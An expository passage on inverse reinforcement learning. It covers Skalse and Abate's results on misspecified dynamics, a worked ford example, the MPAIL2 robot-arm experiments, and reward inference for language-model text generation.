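Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the stricter question of which false assumptions still lead to the right reward. They describe an assumption as a behavioural model, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, such as the softmax choice rule with a particular transition model. Let $f$ be the model the observer assumes and $g$ the one the agent follows. They call $f$ robust to $g$ if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the agent's true reward.

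The definition also requires that $f$ lead to a reward equivalent to the true one when $f$ is correct, that $f$ be able to explain every policy $g$ can produce, and that $f$ and $g$ differ. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, or if they rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes the wrong amount of noise in an agent's choices can still recover the right ranking of policies, but none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to a wrong transition model. The proof covers any model in which behaviour depends on the reward for an action only through its average over the next states, which includes almost every sensible model. The standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor either. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate call this second result more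 surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

This definition treats a tiny error and a huge one alike. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct rankings, but left the question open. Two years later, their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that the answer was worse than they had presumed. The paper measures how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. It first removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, then scales both rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

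A model is now $\epsilon$-robust if every reward the observer could infer lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with the other conditions adjusted to match. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transition model differs even slightly from the real one, no guarantee with $\epsilon$ below 0.5 is possible. In the worst case, the inferred reward may be no more related to the true one than a reward picked at random.

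The ford example shows how this can happen. Suppose the crossing succeeds 81% of the time and the traveller knows this, but the observer thinks the figure is 80%. The observer allows the reward to depend on whether the crossing succeeds, and infers from the traveller's choices that the ford is worth 6 after its cost of 2. Very different pairs of rewards for success and failure give that total.

| Reward for crossing | Reward for failing | Value of the ford at 80% | Value of the ford at 81% |
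|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 1,010 | −4,000 | 6 | 56.1 |
| −990 | 4,000 | 6 | −43.9 |

The observer cannot tell these rewards apart, because they predict the same choices at a success rate of 80%. At the real success rate, one of the extreme rewards makes the ford far better than the road, which is worth 8, and the other makes it far worse. The traveller's true reward cannot be close to both. The figure of 0.5 comes from the same reasoning, since if two candidate rewards are a distance of 1 apart, any third reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

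The example needs rewards in the thousands that almost cancel out, and few travellers have preferences that strong about a ford. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can invalidate a guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. Making the reward independent of the outcome is not enough in general, because potential-based shaping can hide equally large amounts in the reward for each action.

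Viano and colleagues' bound makes the loss proportional to the mismatch. This is consistent with this theorem because the bound concerns how one policy performs in the learner's own environment, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the reward ranks every policy correctly. Their question matters more to someone who wants to know what the agent prefers.

Later work gets better guarantees by assuming more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the shaping in advance with a normalisation, and requires the data to cover the states that matter for that normalisation. The error in the reward then comes from estimating the expert's policy and the action values, and it shrinks as those estimates improve. At the fork, fixing the goal's worth at 10 and the reward for failing at 0 would rule out the extreme rewards in the table.

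*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows for an expert who does not behave as assumed. Its guarantees then include an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall, but they still require the observer to know the dynamics. Neither paper's results contradict the theorem, which applies when the observer has no such restrictions on the reward.

### A robot that learns the dynamics as it goes

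An observer with no prior knowledge of the dynamics can learn about them by acting. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* demonstrates this with real robot arms. Its system, MPAIL2, starts without a simulator, pretrained networks or a reward. For each task, it receives 10 to 15 demonstrations, which contain small camera images and readings of the arm's position but not the commands that produced the movements.

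An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, $z$. A dynamics model predicts the next $z$ from the current one and the robot's command. Both learn only from the robot's own attempts. A reward network scores each step from $z$ to $z'$, and training increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[r(z,z')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot's attempts}}\big[r(z,z')\big]$$

minus a penalty that keeps the reward from changing too abruptly. Steps that look like the demonstrations therefore score well, and steps that appear only in the robot's attempts score badly. Two more networks estimate long-term value and suggest actions. Before each move, a planner imagines many short sequences of commands, scores them with the learned dynamics, reward and value, and favours the best. The robot makes its move, stores the result, and the networks learn from it after each attempt.

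The tasks were to push a block past a line, pick up a block and place it past a line, and put a mug on a plate. The researchers compared MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning and RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that starts from demonstrations. Both baselines received the demonstrators' commands, and RLPD also received a reward. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Method | Push | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
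|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best version saved during training | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, final version | 62% | 68% | 35% |
| MPAIL2 without planning, best version | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| MPAIL2 without planning or a dynamics model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 94% | 12% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pick and place took under 40 minutes of training. The results are good evidence for learning the dynamics, since the version without a dynamics model never succeeded. The comparison with other methods depends on which version of MPAIL2 we use. The researchers chose the best one after testing them all, but the final version did worse than behaviour cloning at pushing and about equally well with the mug. RLPD's scores of zero after so little practice don't show what it could eventually achieve.

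Interaction gives the agent experience of mistakes that a skilled demonstrator rarely makes. When MPAIL2 missed the block early in training, it carried on with the motion, as behaviour cloning did. After about ten minutes of practice, it had learned to try again after a miss. The attempts also give the reward network examples of how not to do the task.

Keeping the reward out of the dynamics model was important. When the reward and value networks also shaped the encoder, its output collapsed in four of five runs. The reward network could then no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's attempts, and total successes fell by more than half.

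The learned networks also helped with new tasks. A robot that had learned to push the block one way took 20 minutes to reach a 90% success rate in the opposite direction, while one that started from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. By the end of training, however, the first had fallen to 64% and the second to 80%. For pick and place, the best success rates were 94% with the learned networks and 53% without, but the final rates were nearly equal, at 47% and 43%.

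A robot that practises learns the real dynamics, which can differ from what the demonstrator believed about them. Here the difference hardly mattered, because the demonstrators had operated the same arms and completed the tasks. Practice also has drawbacks that a simulator avoids. A person had to put the objects back after every attempt, and the researchers confined the arm to a safe area.

### Known transitions in text

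Text generation is a rare case in which the observer knows the transition model exactly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is that text with the token added. The observer therefore does not need to estimate the transition, and there is no room for a false belief about it.

The reward for each token remains ambiguous because of shaping, but the ambiguity cancels over a whole response. Suppose the writer follows the softmax choice rule without discounting, and nothing has any value after the response ends. Adding up the formula for the reward over all the tokens gives

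$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\log P(\text{response}\,|\,\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the difference in total reward between two responses is the difference between their log-probabilities.

The dynamics are no longer this simple when a language model uses tools or talks to people. If it sends a query to a search engine, the next state includes results that it did not write. A model that never searches may have learned that searching is penalized, or it may expect the results to be useless, and an observer can't tell which from its choices alone. Conversations are difficult for the same reason, because the rules don't determine the user's next message, just as the rules of chess don't determine an opponent's reply. An observer can estimate the missing transitions from records of past searches and conversations, but to infer a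 reward from those estimates, the observer must again assume that the model expected what the records show.
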